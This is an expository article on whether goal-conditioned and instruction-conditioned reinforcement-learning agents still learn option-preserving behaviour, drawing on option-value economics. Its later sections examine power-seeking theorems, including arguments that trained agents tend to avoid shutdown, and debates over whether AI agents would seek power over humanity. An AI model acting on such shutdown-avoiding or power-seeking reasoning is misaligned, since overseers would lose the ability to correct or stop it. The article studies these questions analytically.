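# Whether goal-conditioned and instruction-conditioned agents still learn option-preserving behaviours

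## What are goal-conditioned agents and option-preserving behaviours?

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that learns many tasks by trial and error and receives a description of its current goal as input. For example, one trained network can push a box to whichever of several spots on a table its operator specifies. Option-preserving behaviour keeps many future outcomes reachable, even if the agent does somewhat worse at its current goal as a result. This is obviously useful to an agent that must handle many tasks without knowing which one it faces, but it is much less clear whether it is useful to an agent that is given its goal.

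### Reinforcement learning in brief

Both ideas belong to reinforcement learning, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe as the problem of an agent that must learn to behave through trial and error in a changing environment. For example, a delivery robot in an office building is in some state s at each step (where it stands, what it carries) and takes an action a, such as rolling one metre north. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a, called the dynamics of the environment. It also returns a reward, a number that here is 1 when the robot arrives at the right office and 0 at every other step. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end of the delivery.

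The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that its choices lead to more reward.

A reward measures only the present step. To compare states that are several steps from any reward, researchers use a value function V(s), which is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows its policy. They usually discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the robot will arrive on its eighth step, its starting state has a value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If it will arrive on its tenth step, the value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Two wasted steps therefore reduce the value by 19 per cent, even though the parcel still arrives.

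Training usually includes more than one delivery. Each episode draws one task from a task distribution, which is the set of training tasks and the probability of each. If the robot's input doesn't indicate which office the parcel is for, the robot is an unconditioned agent, and at first it can do no better than act in the way that earns the most reward on average across those tasks.

### What the goal input changes

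With goal-conditioning, the training program draws a goal g, such as "office 14", at the start of each episode. The goal selects a reward function r_g, which gives 1 on arrival at office 14 and 0 everywhere else. The walls, the doors and the chance that a wheel slips stay the same. The network receives a description of g along with the state, so the policy becomes π(a | s, g) and the value function becomes V(s, g). The same state can now have a high value for one goal and a low value for another, and the agent can turn left there for office 14 and right for office 3.

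What training maximises is the expected discounted reward, averaged over goals:

J(π) = E_g [ Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ) ]

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson et al., 2026) uses this objective with every goal equally likely. The unconditioned agent's objective also averages over goals, but a goal-conditioned policy can act differently for each g, so it need not compromise between them.

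*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description, which the policy receives, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal and supplies the reward. The agent acts on the description but is rewarded according to the function, and the description is not guaranteed to capture the function perfectly.

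Even with a goal as input, an agent in many environments sees only part of the state. A robot given the goal "office 14", for example, may have no information about where office 14 is. In such environments, the policy depends on an observation o and the goal g, and is written π(a | o, g). *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this formulation to networks that process both images and text.

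### From goal tables to instructions

Researchers usually trace the method to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) instead credits earlier work by Schmidhuber and Huber, who in 1990 and 1991 used extra input patterns to encode the task in a system that learned selective attention. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG learning, keeps a table of the expected number of steps from each situation to each possible goal, for each first action. The policy looks up the current situation and goal and takes the action with the fewest expected steps.

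Kaelbling explained in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper of the same year, that each move from one square to the next gives information about the distance to every goal, whichever goal the agent was heading for. The algorithm can therefore update the table's entries for all goals after each step. With this addition, DG learning handled changing goals with a tenth of the data that standard Q-learning needed. However, the table grows with the square of the number of situations.

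*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced such tables, and the separate value functions per goal that other researchers had used since, with a single network V(s, g; θ), where θ is the network's adjustable parameters. Because the network takes the goal as an input, it can give an estimate for a goal it was not trained on. In one test, the network was trained on goals in three rooms of a small four-room grid, then given goals in the fourth. Its learning transferred only modestly, with the resulting policy scoring about 24 per cent on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. The network did far better when the training goals were a random half of all locations, so that every new goal was close to some it had trained on.

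Schaul and colleagues also distinguished between goals and tasks, though much later writing blurs the two. Changing the goal changes only the reward function, while changing the task may also change the dynamics. For example, two deliveries in the same building have different goals, but a delivery in another building with different doors and floors is a different task.

When rewards come only on success, an agent that never reaches its goal by luck has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by also treating outcomes the agent did reach as goals. For example, a hockey player's shot that misses the net on the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method stores each episode under its original goal and again under a goal the agent reached, with the rewards recalculated to match. This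 is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them, so the same experience can be used to learn about other goals.

They demonstrated the effect on a toy problem in which the agent must turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a penalty at every step until the strings match. A standard algorithm solved it only up to n = 13, but the same algorithm with relabelled episodes solved it up to n = 50, where there are more than a thousand trillion possible strings. They also used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to specified positions. Matthews and colleagues call it the ubiquitous method of relabelling for problems where the agent either succeeds or fails. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still treats the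 universal value function as a standard formulation.

Coordinates and target states are poor ways to describe goals such as washing the dishes, which many different states of a kitchen would satisfy. Researchers therefore began to replace the goal vector with a sentence, which a language component converts into numbers for the policy network, and to base the reward on whether the agent has achieved the goal the sentence describes. An agent that receives its goal in natural language is called an instruction-conditioned agent.

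### Keeping options open, and what resembles it

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* with the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They attribute this to preparedness, the idea that, other things being equal, it is better to have more courses of action available. They describe a measure of this called empowerment, which is the capacity of the information channel from the agent's current actions to its later sensor readings. Empowerment is roughly how much the agent can reliably and perceptibly influence its surroundings, and it is calculated without reference to any goal.

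*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses a simpler measure, the set of states that the agent can reach with positive probability after taking action a in state s. This measure can differ from empowerment because a state that the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching is in the set like any other, but adds almost nothing to empowerment.

The delivery robot's equivalent of the corkscrew might be a master key. Suppose the parcel is for office 14, whose door is open, and the robot goes two steps out of its way to collect a key that opens every room in the building. With γ at 0.9, it gives up 19 per cent of the value of its delivery for access to rooms it doesn't need for this delivery. That loss makes this a clear case of preserving options. If the key had been on the direct route, an observer could not have told whether the robot picked it up to keep its options open or was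 indifferent between taking it and leaving it.

Several other behaviours can look much like option preservation to an observer. One is information gathering, or acting to learn something that will improve later choices. If the robot doesn't know where office 14 is, it does well to stop and scan the floor plan by the lift. Afterwards it can reach exactly the same rooms as before, but it chooses better among the routes. Information gathering can even remove options. If the floor plan hangs behind a door that locks after the robot, going to read it closes off part of the building. Salge and colleagues draw a similar distinction, noting that their measure gives an agent in a highly empowered state no reason to move on, however little of its environment it has seen, whereas curiosity-based methods would drive it to explore. One practical test is to give the robot the floor plan in advance. If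 it was stopping by the lift for information, it should no longer stop there.

Another such behaviour is caution about irreversible steps. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) uses a grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right, with a cliff in between. Random disturbances can push the agent sideways, so the best policy takes a longer path, well back from the edge. This detour does keep many outcomes reachable, since a fall ends the attempt, but the known goal completely explains it, because an agent that falls does not reach the bottom right corner. Without the disturbances, the agent would have no reason to take the detour.

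On the same grid, Schroecker and Isbell found that an agent trained with Hindsight Experience Replay took the shorter and riskier path. Relabelling turns each fall into a success at some other goal, so the agent learns about the real goal only from runs in which it did not fall, and underestimates the danger. A lack of caution can therefore come from the training method, so it is poor evidence about whether the agent values its options.

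Ordinary competence is probably the most common look-alike for option-preserving behaviour. Kaelbling observed that a driver planning a long journey first finds the way to the nearest freeway on-ramp, then follows the freeway, and works out the local streets only near the end. Drivers bound for different towns will pass the same on-ramp, and many destinations are easy to reach from there. But the drivers need not care about keeping those destinations within reach, because the freeway is the quick way to the one town each is going to. If a faster back road to that town opened, such a driver should take it, whereas a driver who cared about keeping other towns accessible might stay on the freeway and accept the delay.

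All of these behaviours can be generic, meaning that the agent shows them in much the same form whatever goal it receives. But a generic behaviour does not necessarily preserve options. If every office on the delivery list lies beyond a door that locks behind the robot, the robot will go through that door at the start of every episode, whatever its goal, and lose access to everything on the near side. A network may also have a habit from training that serves no purpose, such as always circling a pillar on the left. Evidence that a generic behaviour is option-preserving must therefore show that it does not vary with the goal, that it keeps outcomes reachable, and that it would not have arisen anyway from the current goal, a need for information or a risk of accident.

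Agents trained on very many tasks with the goal as an input, such as DeepMind's XLand agents, still experiment with their surroundings and do other things that depend little on which goal they were given. Yet an agent that is told its goal seems to have no reason to keep its options open. For example, a robot that might have to deliver to any room has a reason to fetch the master key, which it seems to lose once it receives "office 14" as an input. Either this argument has exceptions that cover these agents, or they are doing something other than keeping their options open.

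## Why should telling an agent its goal remove the reason to keep options open?

A robot told that its parcel is for office 14 doesn't need the master key because it can treat each delivery as a separate problem, whereas an unconditioned agent has to solve all its deliveries together.

### One maximisation or many

Let V_g(π) be the expected discounted reward that a policy π earns over an episode when the goal is g. An unconditioned agent has one policy for all goals, and training looks for the policy with the highest average:

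max_π E_g [ V_g(π) ]

*A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses an objective of this form. The goal is to find the single policy with the largest total value across N environments. The best policy usually differs from one environment to another, so the shared policy has to do worse in some to do better in others.

A goal-conditioned agent's policy π(a | s, g) amounts to a separate policy π_g for each goal. If p(g) is the probability of drawing goal g, the agent's average reward is Σ_g p(g) V_g(π_g). Changing π_g affects only one term of this sum, so the agent can maximise each term without regard to the others. The best average it can reach is:

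E_g [ max_π V_g(π) ]

According to the separability argument, the best policy for reaching office 14 depends on the building and on the reward for reaching office 14. The reward for reaching office 3 is a separate term in the objective, and nothing the robot does while its goal is office 14 can increase that term. A detour that would help only with office 3 therefore just lowers the robot's reward.

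Zeng and colleagues point out that their joint problem splits into N independent problems if the environments have no states in common. A goal input has the same effect even if every delivery is in the same building. The usual method, which *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) also follows, appends a task identifier to the state, with a 1 for the current task and a 0 for every other task, so the lobby counts as a different state for each office.

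The goal-conditioned agent can never do worse than the unconditioned one, provided that both find their best policies:

E_g [ max_π V_g(π) ] ≥ max_π E_g [ V_g(π) ]

On each goal, any single policy, including the one with the best average, earns at most what the best policy for that goal earns. Its average across goals is therefore at most the average of those best values. The two averages are equal only if that policy is best for every goal that can occur.

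The gap between the two sides is what the agent gains, on average, from knowing its goal at the start. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. It is the most reward the agent should be willing to give up to receive the message "office 14". A large gap means that the right behaviour depends heavily on the goal, but an agent that doesn't know its goal may still not keep its options open.

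### The hub example

Suppose an agent stands in front of four one-way doors, each leading to a different prize. In every episode, one prize chosen uniformly at random is worth 1 and the other three are worth nothing. The agent can collect only one prize, and its goal is to collect the valuable one. Instead of taking a door, it can walk to a hub from which it can still reach all four prizes. This route takes longer, which reduces the discounted reward from 1 to 0.7, equivalent to a delay of between three and four steps with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

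Suppose first that the agent never learns which prize gives the reward. Any door gives it a one-in-four chance of 1, which is worth 0.25. If it goes to the hub, it still has to guess, and a one-in-four chance of 0.7 is worth only 0.175. The agent should therefore go through a door immediately, even though this puts the other three prizes out of reach.

Now suppose a sign in the hub shows which prize gives a reward. An agent that goes there will collect the right prize every time, so the hub is worth 0.7. A door is still worth 0.25, because the agent has to choose it before reading the sign. The agent should therefore go to the hub.

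Finally, suppose the agent receives the goal at the start. The right door is worth 1 and the hub is worth 0.7, so the agent should take the door.

| When the agent learns the goal | Best door | Hub | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25 | 0.175 | Door |
| In the hub | 0.25 | 0.7 | Hub |
| At the start | 1 | 0.7 | Door |

The hub gives access to the same four prizes in every row. An agent that never learns its goal is averaging over four tasks, but it has no use for the hub because averaging gives no option value by itself. Option value comes from information that arrives later, while the agent can still act on it.

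The order of the operations gives the same result. Let a be the agent's first move (a door or the hub) and let π now be its plan for the rest of the episode. The best achievable values are:

- Never: max_a max_π E_g [ V_g(a, π) ] = 0.25
- In the hub: max_a E_g [ max_π V_g(a, π) ] = 0.7
- At the start: E_g [ max_a max_π V_g(a, π) ] = 1

An agent that knows its goal from the start can choose its first move to suit that goal, so it doesn't need to keep plans for other goals available. If the agent instead learns its goal in the hub, it has to make the same first move for every goal but can vary its plan afterwards, so it benefits from a first move that leaves several plans available. An agent that never learns its goal follows one fixed plan, so it has no use for the others.

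The 0.7 matters in only one of the three cases. Suppose there are n prizes and the delay multiplies the payoff by d, a number between 0 and 1. If the agent never learns its goal, a door is worth 1/n and the hub d/n, so any delay makes the hub worse. The same is true if the agent knows its goal from the start, because the right door is then worth 1 and the hub d. But if the agent learns its goal in the hub, the hub is better whenever d is greater than 1/n. That threshold is 0.25 with four prizes and 0.01 with a hundred. Training on more tasks therefore makes flexibility more valuable to an agent that will find out its task later, but makes no difference to one that already knows it.

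Later information can have this effect even if the agent might not get it. If the agent can read the sign with probability q and otherwise has to guess, the hub is worth 0.7 × (q + (1 − q)/4), which is more than 0.25 when q is above 1/7.

An unconditioned agent may do things that look like hedging even when it gains nothing from being able to choose later. Suppose a fifth one-way door leads to a consolation prize of 0.4, whatever the goal. An agent that never learns its goal should take that door, since 0.4 is more than 0.25, but this is a compromise between the goals and puts all four original prizes out of reach. Or suppose the agent could collect every prize on one tour from the hub. It might then go to the hub without expecting to learn anything, because a single fixed plan would work for all four goals.

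### The same condition in economics

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s when looking at decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, and that it is then generally efficient to restrict the activity somewhat.

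*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument in a two-period model. A decision-maker chooses how much of a resource to develop now and how much to develop later, and cannot undo any development. If the uncertainty remains at the second decision, the decision-maker has to pick the plan with the best expected result, as the agent does when it never learns its goal. If the uncertainty is resolved before then, the decision-maker can pick the best action in each case, as the agent does in the hub. The quasi-option value of preservation is the difference between its value with this learning and its value without it.

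The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example with a forest that could become farmland. If the decision-maker waits before choosing, converting the forest brings a total of 140, while preserving it brings 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, so a decision-maker who has learned nothing while waiting should preserve the forest, for an average of 190. One who has learned the forest's value can preserve it in the good case and convert it in the bad one, for an average of 230, so the learning is worth 40. The chapter lists three conditions for a gain of this kind: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. An agent that receives its goal at the start doesn't meet them because it has no uncertainty about the goal, and neither does an agent that never learns its goal, because it has no chance to learn.

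Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two often-confused quantities, quasi-option value and the option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined for investment decisions. In the hub example, the quasi-option value is how much the sign adds for an agent that is going to the hub anyway, which is 0.7 minus 0.175, or 0.525. The option value is the best the decision-maker can do when waiting and learning are possible, minus the best available from a now-or-never choice, which is 0.7 minus 0.25, or 0.45.

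The difference matters because quasi-option value is never negative, so a positive figure doesn't settle whether the agent should go to the hub. Fisher and Hanemann traced a published disagreement about Arrow and Fisher's result to this confusion. Suppose the delay cut the payoff to 0.2. The sign would still add 0.15 to the hub's value, but a door worth 0.25 would be better. For an agent that knows its goal from the start, the hub's quasi-option value is zero, because the hub is worth 0.7 with or without the sign. All four prizes are still reachable from there, so the hub would score as highly as before on a count of reachable outcomes.

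Sometimes an agent can get information only by giving up options, as with the robot's floor plan behind the locking door. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. The hub example shows the same effect if the sign is moved behind a new one-way door that leads to two of the four prizes with no delay. That door is worth 0.5, because half the time the rewarded prize is one of the two and the agent then knows which to take. The hub without its sign is worth only 0.175, so the agent should give up the other two prizes to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann thought this kind of case was less common in environmental decisions, where separate research can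 often answer the question.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked in the opposite direction, from a person's choices to the uncertainty that would explain them. Suppose someone chooses a restaurant now and a dish later. If they know that they will want fish, a menu of fish and meat is worth no more to them than a menu of fish alone. But many people would prefer the longer menu to either of the shorter ones. Kreps showed that a person with such preferences can be understood as someone uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu M then has the form

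W(M) = E_g [ max_{x in M} u_g(x) ]

where g stands for the tastes the person turns out to have and u_g(x) is how much they would then like dish x. This is the same expectation of a maximum as in the hub. Each door is a menu with one item and the hub is a menu with four. Once the agent knows which prize pays, the four-item menu is worth no more than that prize alone.

Kreps's result suggests that an agent that knows its goal but still detours through the hub may be uncertain about something else. That is a reasonable first hypothesis, but the result concerns people whose choices fit a consistent pattern, and a badly trained network might take the detour for no reason. The pattern also doesn't reveal which future tastes a person has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, needed a richer set of choices to identify an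 essentially unique set of possible tastes. They also allowed for people who would sometimes rather commit themselves in advance, so more choice need not always be better.

### What the argument assumes

The inequality is a theorem, so an experiment can't refute it, though one can show that an agent's situation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also has a fairly narrow conclusion, which is that an agent with a known goal has no reason to give up anything to keep options it won't use. If the hub caused no delay, such an agent would be indifferent between the hub and the right door, and might take either. It would also go through the hub if that were the fastest way to its prize, and many known goals may share such a route.

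Five assumptions stand between the theorem and a prediction about what a trained agent will do:

- The goal description is complete and the agent reads it correctly. Otherwise the agent is still uncertain which reward function it faces, and may learn more later. Schaul and colleagues set aside the question of how to represent goals, and in most of their experiments each goal was simply a state for the agent to reach. An instruction in ordinary language is rarely so exact.

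- The agent knows the rules of the world, including where things are and what its actions do. An agent that knows which prize pays but not which door leads to it still has only a one-in-four chance with each door. If it could find out in the hub, the hub would again be worth 0.7 against 0.25. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agent can observe the full state of its environment.

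- Nothing follows the current task. V_g includes only the rewards for goal g, and Andrychowicz and colleagues keep the goal fixed for the whole episode. If the robot had to make another delivery from wherever it finished the first, the master key might be worth collecting after all.

- The network can represent the best policy for every goal. The sum over goals separates only if the agent can change its behaviour for one goal without changing it for the others. A table with its own entry for each state and goal allows this, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all goals. Sharing need not do any harm. When Schaul and colleagues compressed the values for a four-room grid into a few numbers per state and per goal, the resulting policies were already about as good as the optimum, although the value estimates were still improving as they added more numbers. A small grid is weak evidence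 about networks that have to handle very many tasks, however.

- Training finds those policies. The bit-flipping problem has an obvious solution, which is to flip each wrong bit once, but without relabelling the standard algorithm still failed on longer strings. Andrychowicz and colleagues had similar trouble teaching a simulated arm to lift a box to a point in the air. At first they succeeded only by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table and others in the air. In the separability argument, the goals on the table have no bearing on the best policy for the goals in the air. In training, they helped determine whether the arm learned that policy at all.

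## Do most known goals still lead through the same option-rich states?

An agent that knows its goal has no reason to give up reward for options it won't use, but its best route may still run through places that offer many options. Suppose that, in the hub example, only one prize has a door of its own and the other three lie behind the hub. The agent still learns at the start which prize is worth 1. If it is the prize with the door, the agent goes through the door and earns 1. Otherwise, it has to walk to the hub, and the delay reduces its reward to 0.7. If all four goals are equally likely, the agent enters the hub in three quarters of episodes, even though it always knows its goal.

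The agent is only taking the quickest way to one place, though somebody watching might conclude that it likes to keep its options open. If a wall closed off two of the three prizes behind the hub, an agent sent to fetch the third would still walk to the hub. Giving the agent its goal removes the need to average over goals, but different goals can still have the same best first move.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro and Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. They and others include keeping one's options open among these aims.

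### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* puts convergence into mathematical form. It defines the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the value of state s under the best policy for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

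Suppose R gives each state a random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, its current state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

This is the same kind of calculation that gave the hub its value when a sign there showed which prize was rewarded. Apart from the rescaling, a state's power is the expected return for an agent that learns its reward function on arrival and then acts optimally. An agent that already knows its reward function chooses using only its own V*_R, so high power is not in itself a reason to enter a state. In the original hub example, the average optimal value is 0.7 for the hub and 0.25 for each door, but the hub isn't the best first move for any of the four goals.

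An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the same point with a small environment. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, so seeking power here would be suboptimal for most goals.

### When most goals favour the side with more options

The main theorems concern an agent choosing between two branches, one of which offers more options. They show that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour the larger branch. "Most" here means that if you start with any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

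The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the smaller side strictly better, each state on that side can exchange rewards with a matching state on the larger side. The larger side then has the rewards that made the smaller side better, so the new reward function favours the larger side. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours the smaller side has its own counterpart that favours the larger side.

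For this to work at every discount factor, the larger side has to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that for every pattern of visits the agent can make on the smaller side, it can make a matching pattern on the larger side with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way from the fork into either side. The original hub example fails this last condition because the agent can reach every prize behind the hub through that prize's own door. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* calls such symmetries hard to satisfy.

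A further theorem, which is easier to apply, covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. Only the states where such an agent can settle affect its average reward, however long it takes to reach them. If one set of these final states contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

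The discount factor can change the result a lot. In the altered hub example, suppose the four prizes are worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in some order, and the agent keeps receiving its reward for as long as it stays at its prize. There are 24 ways to arrange the prizes. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the best prize, which is behind the hub in 18 of them. But if discounting for the delay multiplies the value of everything behind the hub by 0.7, the door is better whenever its prize is worth 0.8 or more, which happens in 18 arrangements. The hub is better in the other 6.

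None of these theorems requires the agent to be uncertain about its reward function. They describe a whole collection of agents with different reward functions, and each agent could know its own perfectly. The convergence argument therefore still applies to goal-conditioned agents, even though the argument from option value, which relies on that uncertainty, does not.

However, the count weights every ordering of the rewards equally, and a real task distribution may not. In the altered hub example, if the prize with its own door is the goal in nine episodes out of ten, the agent will enter the hub in only one. The measure of power also depends on the distribution, so the shutdown state has the most power if the only possible reward function rewards being shut down.

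The theorems also assume a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example in which the assumption of optimality matters. The agent faces a fork. It can easily reach two final states on one side and can reach three on the other, but two of those three each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power on the side with three. A learning agent would almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so in practice it has more power on the side with two.

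### Why goal-conditioned policies are retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument applies even to non-optimal agents, as long as changing their parameters can redirect their decisions. Suppose a procedure chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, according to a parameter θ. It is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, rearranging the entries of θ makes it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same value of θ twice, then at least n times as many values of θ make the procedure favour B as make it favour A.

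They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that can end in three ways: death by ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. If the agent gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, it chooses death in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four. A procedure can also be retargetable without maximising utility. For example, one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not.

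It also matters whether θ attaches rewards to moves or to outcomes. Suppose the player in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* can move up, down, left or right, or jump, and every move except down would be fatal. If θ attaches rewards to these first moves, most settings favour something other than down. If θ attaches rewards to where the player ends up, most settings favour going down, because the player can reach many more outcomes alive than dead.

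Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, though they acknowledge that this general claim is speculative. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards for items in other rooms will make its agent leave. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms might produce an agent that stays for a key when keys are worth more than swords, and leaves to find a sword when the values are swapped.

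They treat retargetability as a property of training, where a different reward function produces a different policy. But the definition also fits a single trained goal-conditioned policy, with the goal input as θ. This input exists so that an operator can redirect the agent, which makes the policy retargetable by design. In the altered hub example, only one goal sends the agent through the door, and the operator can replace it with any of three others that send the agent to the hub.

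This assumes that the operator gives the agent those other goals and that the network can achieve them. If the operator only asks for the prize with the door or one particular prize behind the hub, the ratio is one to one. A network that ignores its goal input is no more retargetable than the Pac-Man procedure that always chooses death.

### Goals that training leaves open

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues exactly the goal it receives. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that may have learned a different goal that fits its training equally well. Its example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" required the same behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and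 went to the end. A goal-conditioned agent could have the same problem if every training level with an instruction such as "get the coin" had the coin at the end.

Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as the goals under which the agent's training behaviour is optimal. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else. Suppose shutting down is best under one of these goals. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state the agent could visit repeatedly instead, provided the discounted number of visits exceeds one. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these other states creates a new goal. Under this goal, the agent no longer prefers to shut down, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying active. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the training data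 as well as the old one.

If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice or the other favour avoiding shutdown, or 90 per cent when n is 9. When γ is 0.9, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely counts as one of the n if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

This is a theorem with strong assumptions, and Krakovna and Kramar didn't test it experimentally. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The proof also relies on repeated rewards. A delivery robot whose episode ends when it arrives can collect its reward only once, so the proof doesn't show that it has a reason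 to avoid shutdown.

### Does counting goals predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we can infer little about its behaviour from rearranged versions of those values. In his example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of these values would favour staying active. The number of such rearrangements is also not evidence that the agent could easily have had different values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the number of crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

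The objection is convincing for a single agent with fixed values. It is weaker for goal-conditioned agents, because their operators change the goal from one episode to the next. Someone who gives the agent each of the four prizes in turn as its goal will see it enter the hub three times. Thorstad's argument does rule out inferring that, in the remaining episode, the agent will tend towards the hub because of what it would do with other goals.

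Another question is whether every rearrangement deserves equal weight. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but adds that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the training data, which answers part of the objection. But they still assume that training results in a random one of those goals, and Thorstad thinks a capable agent's learning would favour some values over others.

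Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would in fact go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But agents might not go, because one sheep-counting state is much like another, and in that case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

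Adding a thousand empty rooms behind the hub would cause the same problem. The number of reachable states would go up, but no agent looking for a prize would change its route. For a goal-conditioned agent, it is sensible to count the goals it actually receives, weighted by how often it receives them.

Much of Thorstad's paper is about whether agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The claim that they would is much stronger than the claim that many goals lead through the same states, and the second claim does little to support the first.

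In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents may tend to preserve options, but distinguishes this from maximising the chance that those options remain. For example, an agent might choose a room with many doors over a dead end, but do nothing to stop those doors from closing later.

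Gallow also objects, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that if power just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful and the claim that agents want it is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even simple results of this kind show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. He describes an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or energy might, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it and will take at least a small risk to get it.

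This is consistent with the separability argument. Unlike the master key, a fuller battery might make the delivery robot more likely to reach office 14 or any other office. An agent with a known goal therefore has a reason to charge its battery, and charging also gives it more options.

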